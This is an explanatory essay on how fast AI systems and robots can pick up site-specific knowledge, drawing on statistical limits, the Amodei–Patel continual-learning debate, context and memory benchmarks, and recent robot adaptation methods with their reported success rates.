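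The same thing happens with causes at a plant. If the night shift at the dye works always uses raw material from a second supplier, and night batches yield 6 points less, the shift may account for all 6 points, the supplier may, or each may account for 3. The yields would be the same in every case. A million more such nights would measure the total drop very precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from the shift and how much from the supplier.

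A learner that only has to forecast tomorrow night's yield can ignore this, but it matters once the owner asks whether to change supplier. The learner can fall back on its prior, such as what it knows about that supplier from other works, or somebody can run a few night batches with the day's raw material. Even one of these swapped batches is more informative about the cause than all the ordinary nights together. Running them is a form of exploration, and it risks whatever would be lost if the swap went wrong.

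Causes that nearly always vary together are almost as troublesome. Separating the effects of two causes with a correlation of 0.99 takes about 50 times as many observations as if they were uncorrelated, because the required number is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Old logs contain many such pairs because skilled plant operators change several settings together and avoid combinations they expect to fail.

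### Telling a thousand kinds of site apart

Some local knowledge is a choice from a list instead of a number. A control cabinet with ten hidden switches, each up or down, can be in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If all of them are equally likely and the learner can only run tests that pass or fail, it needs at least ten tests to be sure of finding the right state. Nine tests have only 512 possible patterns of results, so a learner that runs nine will be right at most half the time.

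Unreliable tests carry less information. A test that gives the right result 90% of the time provides about 0.53 of a bit, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds:

1 + 0.9·log₂(0.9) + 0.1·log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.53

Identifying one state out of 1,024 takes ten bits. At 0.53 bits per test, that requires at least about 19 tests, and practical methods need more. A learner that tests each switch three times and goes with the majority result uses 30 tests, and still gets the whole cabinet right only about 75% of the time.

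Lucas and colleagues base their proofs on Fano's inequality, a general version of this limit. For the cabinet, it means the chance of a wrong answer after n unreliable tests is at least (9 − 0.53n)/10. After ten tests, any learner is wrong at least 37% of the time.

The bound still allows a learner to use fewer tests in two ways. If half of all cabinets are in the same factory setting, the learner can check for that setting first and will need only six reliable tests on average. It can also find an observation with more than two possible results. A photograph of the wiring label inside the door may carry all ten bits, in which case a learner that knows where to find the label needs only one observation.

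Very rare failures are slow to learn about for another reason. Under the statistical rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show from local experience alone that a valve sticks less than once in 1,000 batches, a plant would have to run about 3,000 batches without seeing it stick.

### Three frames of a falling apple

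Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the boldest claim about how few observations a mind could need. It is set on an Earth where the average person is about as clever as our best students. Stars begin to flicker in binary code, one bit a second. The first message lasts a month and a half and contains about four million bits. Scientists work out that it is a picture of a world with different dimensions from ours, and they infer that world's physics as more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. By the fifth picture, they can predict nearly all of what they see.

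Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory might not be the reasoner's favourite by then, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

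He accepts the limits described above. One bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that people hear that a limit exists and assume it must be near what humans manage. He compares this to a supernova, whose power output is also limited but is still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

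His case is strong if we count only bits. Ten bits are enough to pick one kind of site out of 1,024, and a compressed photograph can easily contain a million. But those bits may not bear on the question. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined this problem in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) and observed that a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is hardly better than a toy camera.

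titotal grants that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle shift more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame makes it possible to detect acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest has fallen about 5 mm by the second frame, 22 mm by the third and 49 mm by the fourth. Three positions are the fewest from which anybody could calculate an acceleration, and the fourth is the first that could show whether it stays constant. After that, returns diminish quickly. As titotal asks, what would frame 2,001 add to the first 2,000?

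A theory of gravity has to explain much more than constant acceleration. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, so two apples should too. titotal estimates the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart at about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. If every frame gave an independent measurement of the force, with the breeze as its noise, the formula for n would require about 10²⁰ frames just to reduce the error to the size of the force. A webcam would take about 100 billion years to record them.

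Even that is too optimistic, because the breeze isn't independent noise. Two apples close together alter the flow of air around them, and titotal notes that this could draw them very slightly towards each other. A learner that only has webcam footage of the apples in air can't separate this pull from gravity, just as it can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the supplier using the dye works' logs. In the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects, but he used a ball of about 160 kg, a delicate balance, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

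Other explanations fit the video equally well. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with the same force regardless of mass. To prefer Newton's explanation, the reasoner would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view lies just out of sight. Favouring general relativity over Newton is harder still, because the video contains none of the historical evidence for it, which included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree a century and the slight bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

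titotal was arguing against a strong reading of the story, on which the reasoner gives these theories a high probability. That reading fails. Yudkowsky's own words allow a weaker one, in which the reasoner merely has general relativity on its list, and this is much easier to defend. The mathematics that Einstein needed existed before he had a use for it, and a powerful enough mind might work through many possible theories without looking at anything. To find out which of them is true, it would still need observations that come out differently under each.

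Limited computing power could also prevent a real learner from drawing every conclusion that its data support. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, compares this to finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities. The map contains the answer, but checking every possible route would take longer than the universe will last. It argues that fast learners are fast because they reuse patterns they worked out earlier, and that a superintelligence that starts with no knowledge is impossible. Some answers aren't in the data at all. If a man says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third.

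An AI that arrives at a factory already knows about gravity, pumps and dye, so it is in a far better position than the reasoner with the webcam. titotal agrees that no real advanced AI would be so short of information. The weaker reading of Yudkowsky's claim has a practical use for such an AI. A learner that can think of many more explanations avoids the problem with the valve model, which could never identify a 5-litre valve, and an explanation that starts out unlikely can quickly become as probable as its rivals.

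A perfect learner might start by giving odds of one in a million to the explanation that the bottles were underfilled because the factory next door was drawing water. If each new reading is ten times more probable under this explanation than under the alternatives, the explanation reaches even odds after six readings and a probability of about 99% after eight. But the readings will be that informative only if some are taken while the factory is drawing water and others while it isn't.

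## Can reading the records replace months on the job?

A new software engineer may need six months to understand a company's codebase. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks an AI can skip most of that time by reading the code into its context. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that this gives the model everything the engineer needed to learn on the job: "the model just did it in the context".

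Amodei also said that a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, could take a person days or weeks to read. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. An employee who did nothing but read for six months, or about 1,000 hours, would get through some 20 million tokens. Patel himself put six months of human learning at 10 to 100 million tokens of context.

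But employees spend only part of those months reading. Patel replied that code is unusual because a codebase is a written memory of the work that went into it, and few other jobs have one. His video editors spend many months learning what his audience likes, what he likes, and how to balance the two. He has tried to build AI tools for simpler tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", he said, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee.

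Amodei answered that a future AI would gather this knowledge by watching Patel's earlier interviews, studying the history of edits, reading what viewers wrote online, and questioning Patel and his staff. He gave roughly even odds that within one to three years an AI would match an editor with six months' experience. Two months earlier, Patel had written that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

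They also disagree about what AI companies' spending shows. The companies build practice environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser, and Patel argues that this would be pointless if models could soon pick up such skills at work. Amodei says the aim is to make models general. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised badly, and training on broad text from the web fixed that. He expects the same from a broad range of practice tasks. Raventós and colleagues' results with linear functions made this expectation look reasonable, though an office job is very different from a linear function.

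Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI in the newsletter Interconnects, had already disputed Patel's earlier essay, from June 2025. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes that essay as calling the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Lambert argues that this lack doesn't matter for the path AI progress is on, and that solving it would produce a new type of AI rather than a refinement of today's. He may be right about progress in general, but a model could become far more capable every year and still start at each plant without knowledge specific to that site.

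### Four obstacles

At the bottling plant, syrup thickens in the cold and the valves underfill the bottles. An AI that starts work there could get this wrong in four ways. The technicians may know about the problem but never have written it down. One of them may have described it in a 2019 maintenance report that the AI never opens. The AI may have that report in its context, along with 300 others, and still set the valves as if it hadn't read it. Or it may correct the valves all winter, lose its context in the spring, and underfill the bottles again in November.

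Developers have three main remedies: longer contexts, memory files (notes that an AI writes and rereads later), and updates to the weights. Each helps with only some of these obstacles.

| Obstacle | Longer contexts | Memory files | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written it down | No help until someone records it | Keep the answers once the AI has asked | No help until someone records it |
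| It is written, but the AI doesn't find it | Help if all the records fit | Help by noting where things are | May help if training covers the records |
| It is in the context, but the AI doesn't use it | Can make this worse | May help by shortening what the AI has to read | May help if training teaches the model to use its context |
| The AI learned it, but didn't keep it | Postpone the loss | Help until the notes go out of date | Help unless later training overwrites it |

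### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the value of human workers, who can learn such a task from a few corrections. Each lab prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for one small task in each lab.

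But the biologist could now put a dozen labelled dots from her own slides into a model's context instead of building a custom pipeline. That might be enough if the model has seen many other ways of preparing slides. She would still have to label the dots, which is little work for one task. But Patel points out that a job involves a hundred such judgements a day, which change from one day to the next. Labelling a dozen examples for each would be quite a lot of work.

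In the interview, Patel also mentioned an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in codebases they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR listed the developers' unwritten knowledge of their codebases, which the AI tools couldn't read, among the likely reasons for the slowdown.

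That result is out of date, because the tools ran on models that have long been replaced. A METR follow-up reported in February 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, though METR considered the new estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The original trial was also a hard test for an AI new to the site, because it measured whether the AI could help people who had already worked there for years. A developer in her first week might have gained a lot from the same tools.

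Records can reveal some unwritten knowledge. If Patel has kept his raw recordings, an AI could compare each one with the published episode and find hundreds of decisions about what to cut that no editor had to explain, which somewhat weakens his example. But if the editors always cut long pauses and technical digressions together, the AI would still have to ask Patel which of the two he dislikes.

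Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Patel's essay of June 2026, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that models have improved quickly in areas where training can rerun the same situation many times. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same piece of software with a missing feature and see which attempts work, but can't do the same with a court case, an election or a new business. There the result comes only once and may take months to arrive, so it is difficult to tell which action made the difference.

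Patel writes mainly about how an AI learns a trade, but some facts about a single site are like this too. An AI that has run many bottling lines still has to find out whether this plant's biggest customer will put up with a late delivery, and the plant can test that only so many times before it loses the customer.

### When the answer is in the context

Even complete records help only if the model applies them. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University tested this with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The contexts contain invented or obscure knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a product that doesn't exist. Each includes everything its tasks require, so the model doesn't have to search. Without the context, the model they checked solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

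With the context, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%, while the newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do much better.

The marking is also very strict. Tasks have about 17 criteria on average, and an answer fails if it misses one. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. So a score of 23.7% is compatible with answers that are mostly right. Whether that is good enough depends on the site. A report is still useful if one figure is missing, but leaving a step out of a start-up procedure may wreck the machine.

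In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had the manual for a fictional drone delivery system. The user wanted to send hazardous material in gusting wind and asked for a command that would skip the safety checks. The model identified the command as missing from the manual and refused to use it. But its safe alternative left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

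Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type of error, and one answer could contain several types. GPT-5.1 ignored information in the context in 55% of its failures and misapplied information in 62%. Across the ten models, the better ones tended to ignore information less often, but they misapplied it about as often as the weaker ones.

The models may have had trouble seeing what the tasks required. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) checked about 17,500 of the requirements behind these tasks and traced 95.5% of them to something in the task or its context, usually an explicit statement. Only 0.4% couldn't be derived from the context. Twelve methods meant to help models work with their contexts did little better than giving the models the full text.

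The models did worst when they had to work out a rule for themselves. They solved about 12% of the tasks that required finding patterns in data or reasoning inside a simulated environment, around six percentage points less than on tasks with stated rules and procedures. Like Lepori and colleagues' hidden maps, this suggests that an AI would learn more from a plant's manuals than from its logs, even though logs take less work to collect because nobody has to write them.

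Longer contexts don't solve this. Every model that Dou and colleagues examined got worse as the input grew, and the solving rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell by more than 20% between the shortest inputs and those above 120,000 tokens. Amodei told Patel that this kind of decline may happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. He regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, in which developers have to train at the greater length and find enough memory on the chips for everything the model has read. If he's right, a plant could eventually load all its maintenance reports at once, and the AI would no longer have to guess which one to open, though it would still have to notice the line about syrup.

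A plant's records also include drawings, charts and photographs. *CLBench-V* (2026) tests models on such material and separates three failures: missing the evidence, misusing information in the context, and failing to learn new knowledge from it. This distinction is useful for anyone trying to fix an AI at a site, because a better search tool might reduce missed evidence but wouldn't help a model that has read the right drawing and misunderstood it.

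Dou and colleagues suggest training models on documents that contain unfamiliar knowledge, so that they have to rely on the context. A developer could correct poor use of context this way once for all its customers, whereas somebody has to collect unwritten knowledge again at each plant. If poor use of context is most of what holds AI back today, a single new model could sharply cut the cost of learning a site.

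### Does experience at a site add up?

An AI that works at a site for months should get better at working there. To measure that improvement, researchers have to separate what the AI learned at the site from what it could already do, since a strong model may score well on every task without learning anything.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts every task fresh. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

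gain = (score with experience − score when fresh) / (maximum score − score when fresh)

One test uses a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure names. The column for whether a purchase is verified is called "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The AI answers 40 questions, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. A system that needs nine queries per question without experience and six with it scores 0.4 and 0.6. If the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.6, or 33%. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the AI has learned becomes wrong.

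The other tests cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that earlier ones taught something useful for later ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain, 25.4%, with all its earlier work left in the context. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with the same setup, so there was no sign that the stronger model learned more from experience. The newest OpenAI and Google models tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

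Memory systems mostly did no better than keeping everything in the AI's context. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% that way and 7.8% when it had to keep its own notepad. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system. But GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. Mem0 cost about the same as keeping everything in context. The quality of the notes seems to matter more than whether an AI keeps them.

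Experience helped the best system most in sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and made almost no difference in the software test. The software result bears on Amodei's example but doesn't contradict him, because he was talking about what a model gets from reading the code, and a fresh copy can read it again each time. But Asawa and colleagues include only tasks on which a fresh system falls well short of the maximum, so there was still something to learn from experience.

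They also found that systems often persisted in an early mistake even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. At a plant, this could be worse than forgetting, because a new copy of the AI would at least look at the valves again.

Such results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. If the tasks are unrelated, even a perfect memory can't help. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks take too little account of how their tasks relate. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the AGENTCL benchmark uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test both memory and the ability to combine lessons from earlier tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* links 100 subtasks in each of five fields. Working through them in order generally improved performance, though the gains varied a lot by model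 and field.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests the newest models and comes closest to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles and include about 24,000 files and 19 simulated applications. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job. The AI has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later ones build on earlier work. It can keep notes, but its weights stay fixed. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

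It is hard to tell from these scores how much the AI learned. An AI that never improved, and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, would pass about 46% of all assignments and finish 24% of the ladders, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. Opus 5 may have learned a good deal while the assignments got harder, or nothing at all. Feedback had a clearer effect. When systems received comments on failed work and one more attempt, their completion rates rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Patel's complaint that he can't coach a model still has some merit, although a few comments on one piece of work are much less feedback than an editor gets in six months.

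### Notes or new weights?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares an AI's loss of context to anterograde amnesia, in which a person can't form new long-term memories. The simplest remedy is a file of notes. A commenter on Patel's December essay suggested that a good enough model with such notes might need no other form of continual learning, because it could work out new situations as it went.

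Notes can also make an AI perform worse when they come from a different type of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an AI repaired code over 12 rounds and saved instructions that passed a test. With one shared memory for every type of task, it scored slightly worse on average than an AI that never saved anything, because instructions for one type interfered with others. It scored better than both when each type had its own memory, with a gain of 0.063 over the shared memory on a scale from 0 to 1.

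A company that runs an AI in two factories can easily give each copy only its own factory's notes, so nothing learned in one can spoil the work in the other. Change within a factory is harder to handle. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows an AI that keeps everything it knows in a folder of scripts and notes while it works through unfamiliar interactive tasks. The AI usually carried the rule it had learned over to the next task but dropped the script that had established it. Out-of-date notes sometimes made it do worse, though this was repairable. In a factory, a note that says "open valve 3 by two turns" can mislead the AI after somebody replaces valve 3, especially if the AI no longer has the measurements behind it.

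Patel thinks that notes and contexts won't be enough, and that lessons have to go back into the weights. In his June essay he argues that a context can't keep growing with every user and every month, and that people learn partly by compressing what they experience, which helps them apply it elsewhere. He also thinks AI companies waste their best data. The way real organisations work and the mistakes a model makes in them only become clear once the model is in use, and almost none of that information improves the next version.

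*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared notes and weight updates on the same tests. It tried eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the model's instructions or playbook. Four train all the weights, and the last two compress what the model has read or make small temporary adjustments.

The model first learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the instructions had adapted to biology. The only method in the comparison to finish all three subjects at or above its starting level was a form of fine-tuning that also keeps the model close to its own earlier answers. In this case, a company could avoid GEPA's loss by saving the finance instructions before starting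 on biology.

That wouldn't have helped in a test on annual reports. The model had to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its report, training on each year in turn from 2015 to 2020. The pattern is faint, and before training the model was right about half the time. ACE fitted past years better but failed on future ones, and GEPA learned general rules of thumb that didn't help on future years either. The cautious fine-tuning reached about 62% on future years. An AI that writes a rule in its notes after every bad week at a plant could make the same mistake as ACE and treat that week's noise as a fact about the plant.

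Changing the weights risked damaging what the model already knew. In a third test, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 without losing those that hadn't. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the cautious fine-tuning that had done so well on annual reports, that score fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, handled changed facts better but did badly on the annual reports, where even a sensible prediction often earns no reward. A factory has both problems, since its pumps get replaced and its yields are noisy.

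The last test most resembles a single site. An AI carried out chains of actions in a web application, such as creating an email label in Gmail, renaming it and attaching it to a message, so each step depended on what it had already done. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The small model completed none of the three-step chains without training. After fine-tuning on successful examples from a stronger AI, it completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

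Both methods therefore helped when the application stayed the same and earlier attempts were a good guide to later ones. The playbook is the simpler choice for a plant because an engineer can read it and delete any wrong lines, whereas an error about valve 3 in a model's weights is much harder to find.

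## How fast do robots adapt to a new setting?

An AI can read a fault log, but nobody writes down how far a floor gives under a robot's foot. A robot has to learn such facts through its cameras and joints, or from somebody who shows it what to do. Several recent robot models learn this way within minutes.

Many of the most striking results concern a new task in a familiar place, such as a robot learning to open a jar from a single demonstration. If the robot then moves to another kitchen, where the camera hangs lower and the lids are tighter, it faces a familiar task in a new place. Only this second case is site variation, and a robot that learns tasks quickly might still adjust slowly to new kitchens. The two cases overlap when a site has its own way of doing a job. For example, a robot shown a laundry's unusual way of folding sweaters would be learning both a new task and a local practice.

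### New tasks from one demonstration

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) presents a robot model that learns new tasks in context. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which record images and movements, and the recording goes into the model's context. The company tested ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average. This rose to 83% after ten small updates to the weights using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations).

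These are the company's own figures. The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, so Generalist thinks the model is slightly rearranging what it already knows. But the model's context holds only 30 seconds. One demonstration might teach it to open a jar, but it couldn't learn this way that the jars delivered on Mondays have tighter lids.

Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, also from August 2026, describes a model that learns longer tasks from one video of a person doing them. Skild's staff began recording a demonstration of potting a plant at 9:16 p.m., and by 9:27 the robot was doing the task by itself. S1 had no training on potting plants, making pancakes or making pour-over coffee. Some of these tasks take up to ten minutes.

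Skild also trained two models on the same 100,000 hours of data, one that follows videos and one that follows written instructions. On tasks missing from the training data, the video model completed 66% of the steps and the instruction model completed 9%. These scores don't measure how often a robot would finish a whole task alone, because people intervened after a failed step so that the robot could attempt the next one. If a task had ten steps, and each succeeded 66% of the time independently of the others, the robot would finish without help about once in 64 attempts. Real steps aren't independent, so the true rate could be much higher.

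The companies explain the ability differently. Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from demonstrations and finds it hard to pinpoint why the model can. One of its guesses is that the model learned to detect and continue the repeated cycles that are common in physical work. Skild did train S1 to do this, by specifying each training task only through a demonstration. Skild credits the ability to the scale of the data and the diversity of the tasks. When a scene allows many tasks, the model has to use the demonstration to determine which one to do.

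Austin Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, tested how the diversity of training tasks affects a robot's ability to learn new ones from a demonstration. Their model, Behavior Prompting Policy, repeatedly finds the point in the demonstration that best matches its own progress and uses what comes next as a guide. They trained it on up to 2,000 simulated drawing tasks and tested it on copying new drawings made by a person. For the same total number of demonstrations, training on more drawings with fewer demonstrations of each worked better. The error on new drawings kept falling until the model had trained on about 1,000 drawings. For simple tabletop tasks, a few hundred were enough.

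This resembles what Raventós and colleagues found with linear functions. A real robot trained on only three ways of folding a sweater had trouble telling which one a demonstration called for. It folded the bottom up correctly in 15 of 25 attempts, while a version given written instructions succeeded in all 25. In most of its failures, the robot competently performed a different fold.

In these experiments, objects moved between the demonstration and the robot's attempt, but the scene and the objects themselves stayed the same. The results are therefore about new tasks. They make it plausible that training at many sites would teach a robot to adapt to new sites, but Patel and colleagues didn't vary the sites.

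Skild ran one test that is closer to the variation between sites. It took a familiar task, shifted the objects by up to 30 cm, then replaced them with similar ones, and finally arranged them so that half the movements required the opposite arm. The video model coped with the moved and replaced objects, so the video didn't have to match the scene closely. It got much worse only in the last arrangement, where the performance of the model with written instructions fell up to three times as much. A chain of cafés might therefore be able to use one video in nearly every branch, except where the coffee machine is at the other end of the counter.

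### A familiar task with a moved camera

Most of the models in the remaining tests are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They already work despite some differences between places. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called π0.5 on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. Without adaptation, the model succeeded about 96% of the time when the lighting or the table and background textures changed, but 48.5% of the time when the camera moved.

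Li and colleagues argue that the model still knew how to do the tasks but misjudged where things were. To test this, they froze the whole model and added a small correction to the numbers, called features, that it extracts from each image:

new feature = (1 + γ) × old feature + β

The correction has a γ and a β for each of 2,048 features, or about 4,000 adjustable numbers in a model with billions. After training on one demonstration of each task from the new camera position, the model succeeded 87.1% of the time. A larger correction inside the part that processes images raised this to 90.8%.

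"One-shot" here means one demonstration per task. A robot that does 40 tasks would need 40 new demonstrations after someone bumped its camera, even though all the tasks had failed for the same reason.

In *Domain Arithmetic*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model's performance on all tasks using a demonstration of only one. Fine-tuning on that demonstration, the obvious method, mostly teaches the model the demonstrated task. With one demonstration in each of LIBERO's five scenes, fine-tuning reduced π0.5's average success from 54.5% to 31.5%.

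Their method, DART, cancels out the task. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on a demonstration from the new camera position, and another copy on the same task seen from the old position. Both copies learn the task, but only one learns about the new camera. Leaving aside a step that filters out noise, DART then computes

adapted weights = original weights + 0.8 × (change from new camera − change from old camera)

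In a test of a real robot arm on five tasks, one demonstration of stacking a cube from a new camera viewpoint raised average success from 43% to 82% (from 26 to 49 of 60 attempts). The robot also got much better at picking up an aubergine, which nobody had demonstrated from that viewpoint. Stacking the cube remained difficult even after the correction for the camera, and the robot succeeded in only 5 of 12 attempts.

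Kang and colleagues also tested the larger correction from Li's team with the same five demonstrations in simulation. It averaged 74%, while DART averaged 79%. Li's team had reported 91% for the correction with a demonstration of every task. The camera positions may have differed in difficulty, but the drop from 91% to 74% suggests that some of the earlier success came from having more local data.

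A different arm was harder to correct for than a different camera. When Kang and colleagues moved a model from one make of arm to another in simulation, DART raised the model's success rate from 62% to 69%.

Robots may be able to adapt to some camera changes without demonstrations. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) uses a second model to redraw each image as seen from the old camera position, in about 30 milliseconds. This can fail when the new position is far from the old one or when large parts of the scene are hidden. Mounting a wrist camera at a different angle can cause a subtler mistake, according to *WARP-VLA* (2026). The robot may still line up the object with the usual spot in the image, even though the gripper is no longer in the usual place relative to the camera.

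### How a humanoid adjusts to a load

A robot's cameras cannot show that a basket is heavier than it looks or that a joint has worn. In *FADA*, Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) adapted two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to such differences. Their controller combines a planner, which predicts how the body should move over roughly the next eighth of a second, with an executor, which chooses the motor commands that should produce this movement. A heavier load changes the commands the robot needs, but usually not the plan.

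The method works as follows.

1. In simulation, train both parts on the task with a variety of loads, floors and motor strengths.
2. In the new setting, let the robot attempt the task for about two minutes. Fifty times a second, record the command it sends and how its body then moves.
3. Freeze the planner. Train a small add-on to the executor, so that it can tell from each recorded movement which command produced it.
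4. Run the robot again with the old planner and the corrected executor.

Suppose the planner calls for the arm to rise by 10 cm, but the usual command raises it by only 7 cm because the robot is holding a basket. The failed attempt is still a correct example of how to raise the loaded arm by 7 cm. From about 6,000 such examples, the executor learns which command now produces each movement, so it can work out the one for 10 cm. Nobody has to demonstrate the task in the new setting or score the robot's attempts.

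On real robots, adaptation raised the number of successes from two out of ten to nine out of ten, with five attempts at each of two tasks. The tasks were walking out and back along a ramp and dragging a laundry basket of about 6 kg. On three other real-robot tasks, which measured how accurately the robot followed a speed or a movement, the error fell by 27% on average.

In simulation, recording for longer than two minutes brought little further improvement. The formula for local observations would suggest this for a load, because a few numbers describe it and it affects thousands of readings. When Xie and colleagues retrained the whole executor on two minutes of data instead of training a small add-on, the robot did worse than with no adaptation in all three simulated tests.

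They found the method's limit by adding weight to the simulated T1's torso. The robot's original training had covered loads of up to 6 kg. With two minutes of practice at each weight, it improved substantially with loads of up to 20 kg, but at 30 kg it fell so soon that the recordings were too short to learn from. Each fall would also have broken parts of a real robot, and perhaps damaged whatever it was carrying.

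*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adapts while the robot works, without the practice session, by comparing commands with movements. It considers three explanations for any mismatch: the body is unchanged, it scales and shifts every command, or its response depends on its situation, as when it picks up something heavy. Each explanation gains weight when it predicts the next movements well, as in the Bayesian average over possible tasks. If the arm moves half as far as it should, the method detects this within four to six short sequences of commands and then sends stronger commands.

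Zhang and colleagues tested RoboAda in simulation with five robot models and eleven hidden changes, including weakened joints, delays and loads. It raised average success from 28% to 63% without changing the models' weights. RoboAda also allows for the possibility that nothing has changed, which protects an unaltered robot from needless corrections. On such a robot, one rival method cut a model's success from 95% to 47.5%, while RoboAda left it at 95%.

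Skild's 2025 model for walking robots, LocoFormer, also adapts to unfamiliar bodies. It receives no information about what kind of body it controls, and adjusts as recent experience accumulates in its context. Skild's account of S1 describes this ability but gives no success rates.

| What changed | Source | Local data | Success before | Success after | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Generalist AI | One demonstration | – | 59% | Real robots |
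| Task | Generalist AI | About 50 demonstrations | – | 83% | Real robots |
| Task | Skild AI | One video | 9% of steps, with written instructions | 66% of steps | Real robots |
| Camera | Li and colleagues | One demonstration per task | 48.5% | 87.1% | Simulation |
| Camera | Kang and colleagues | One demonstration | 43% | 82% | Real arm |
| Arm | Kang and colleagues | One demonstration | 62% | 69% | Simulation |
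| Slope or load | Xie and colleagues | Two minutes of attempts | 20% | 90% | Real humanoids |
| Load, joints, delays and others | Zhang and colleagues | Movements during the task | 28% | 63% | Simulation |

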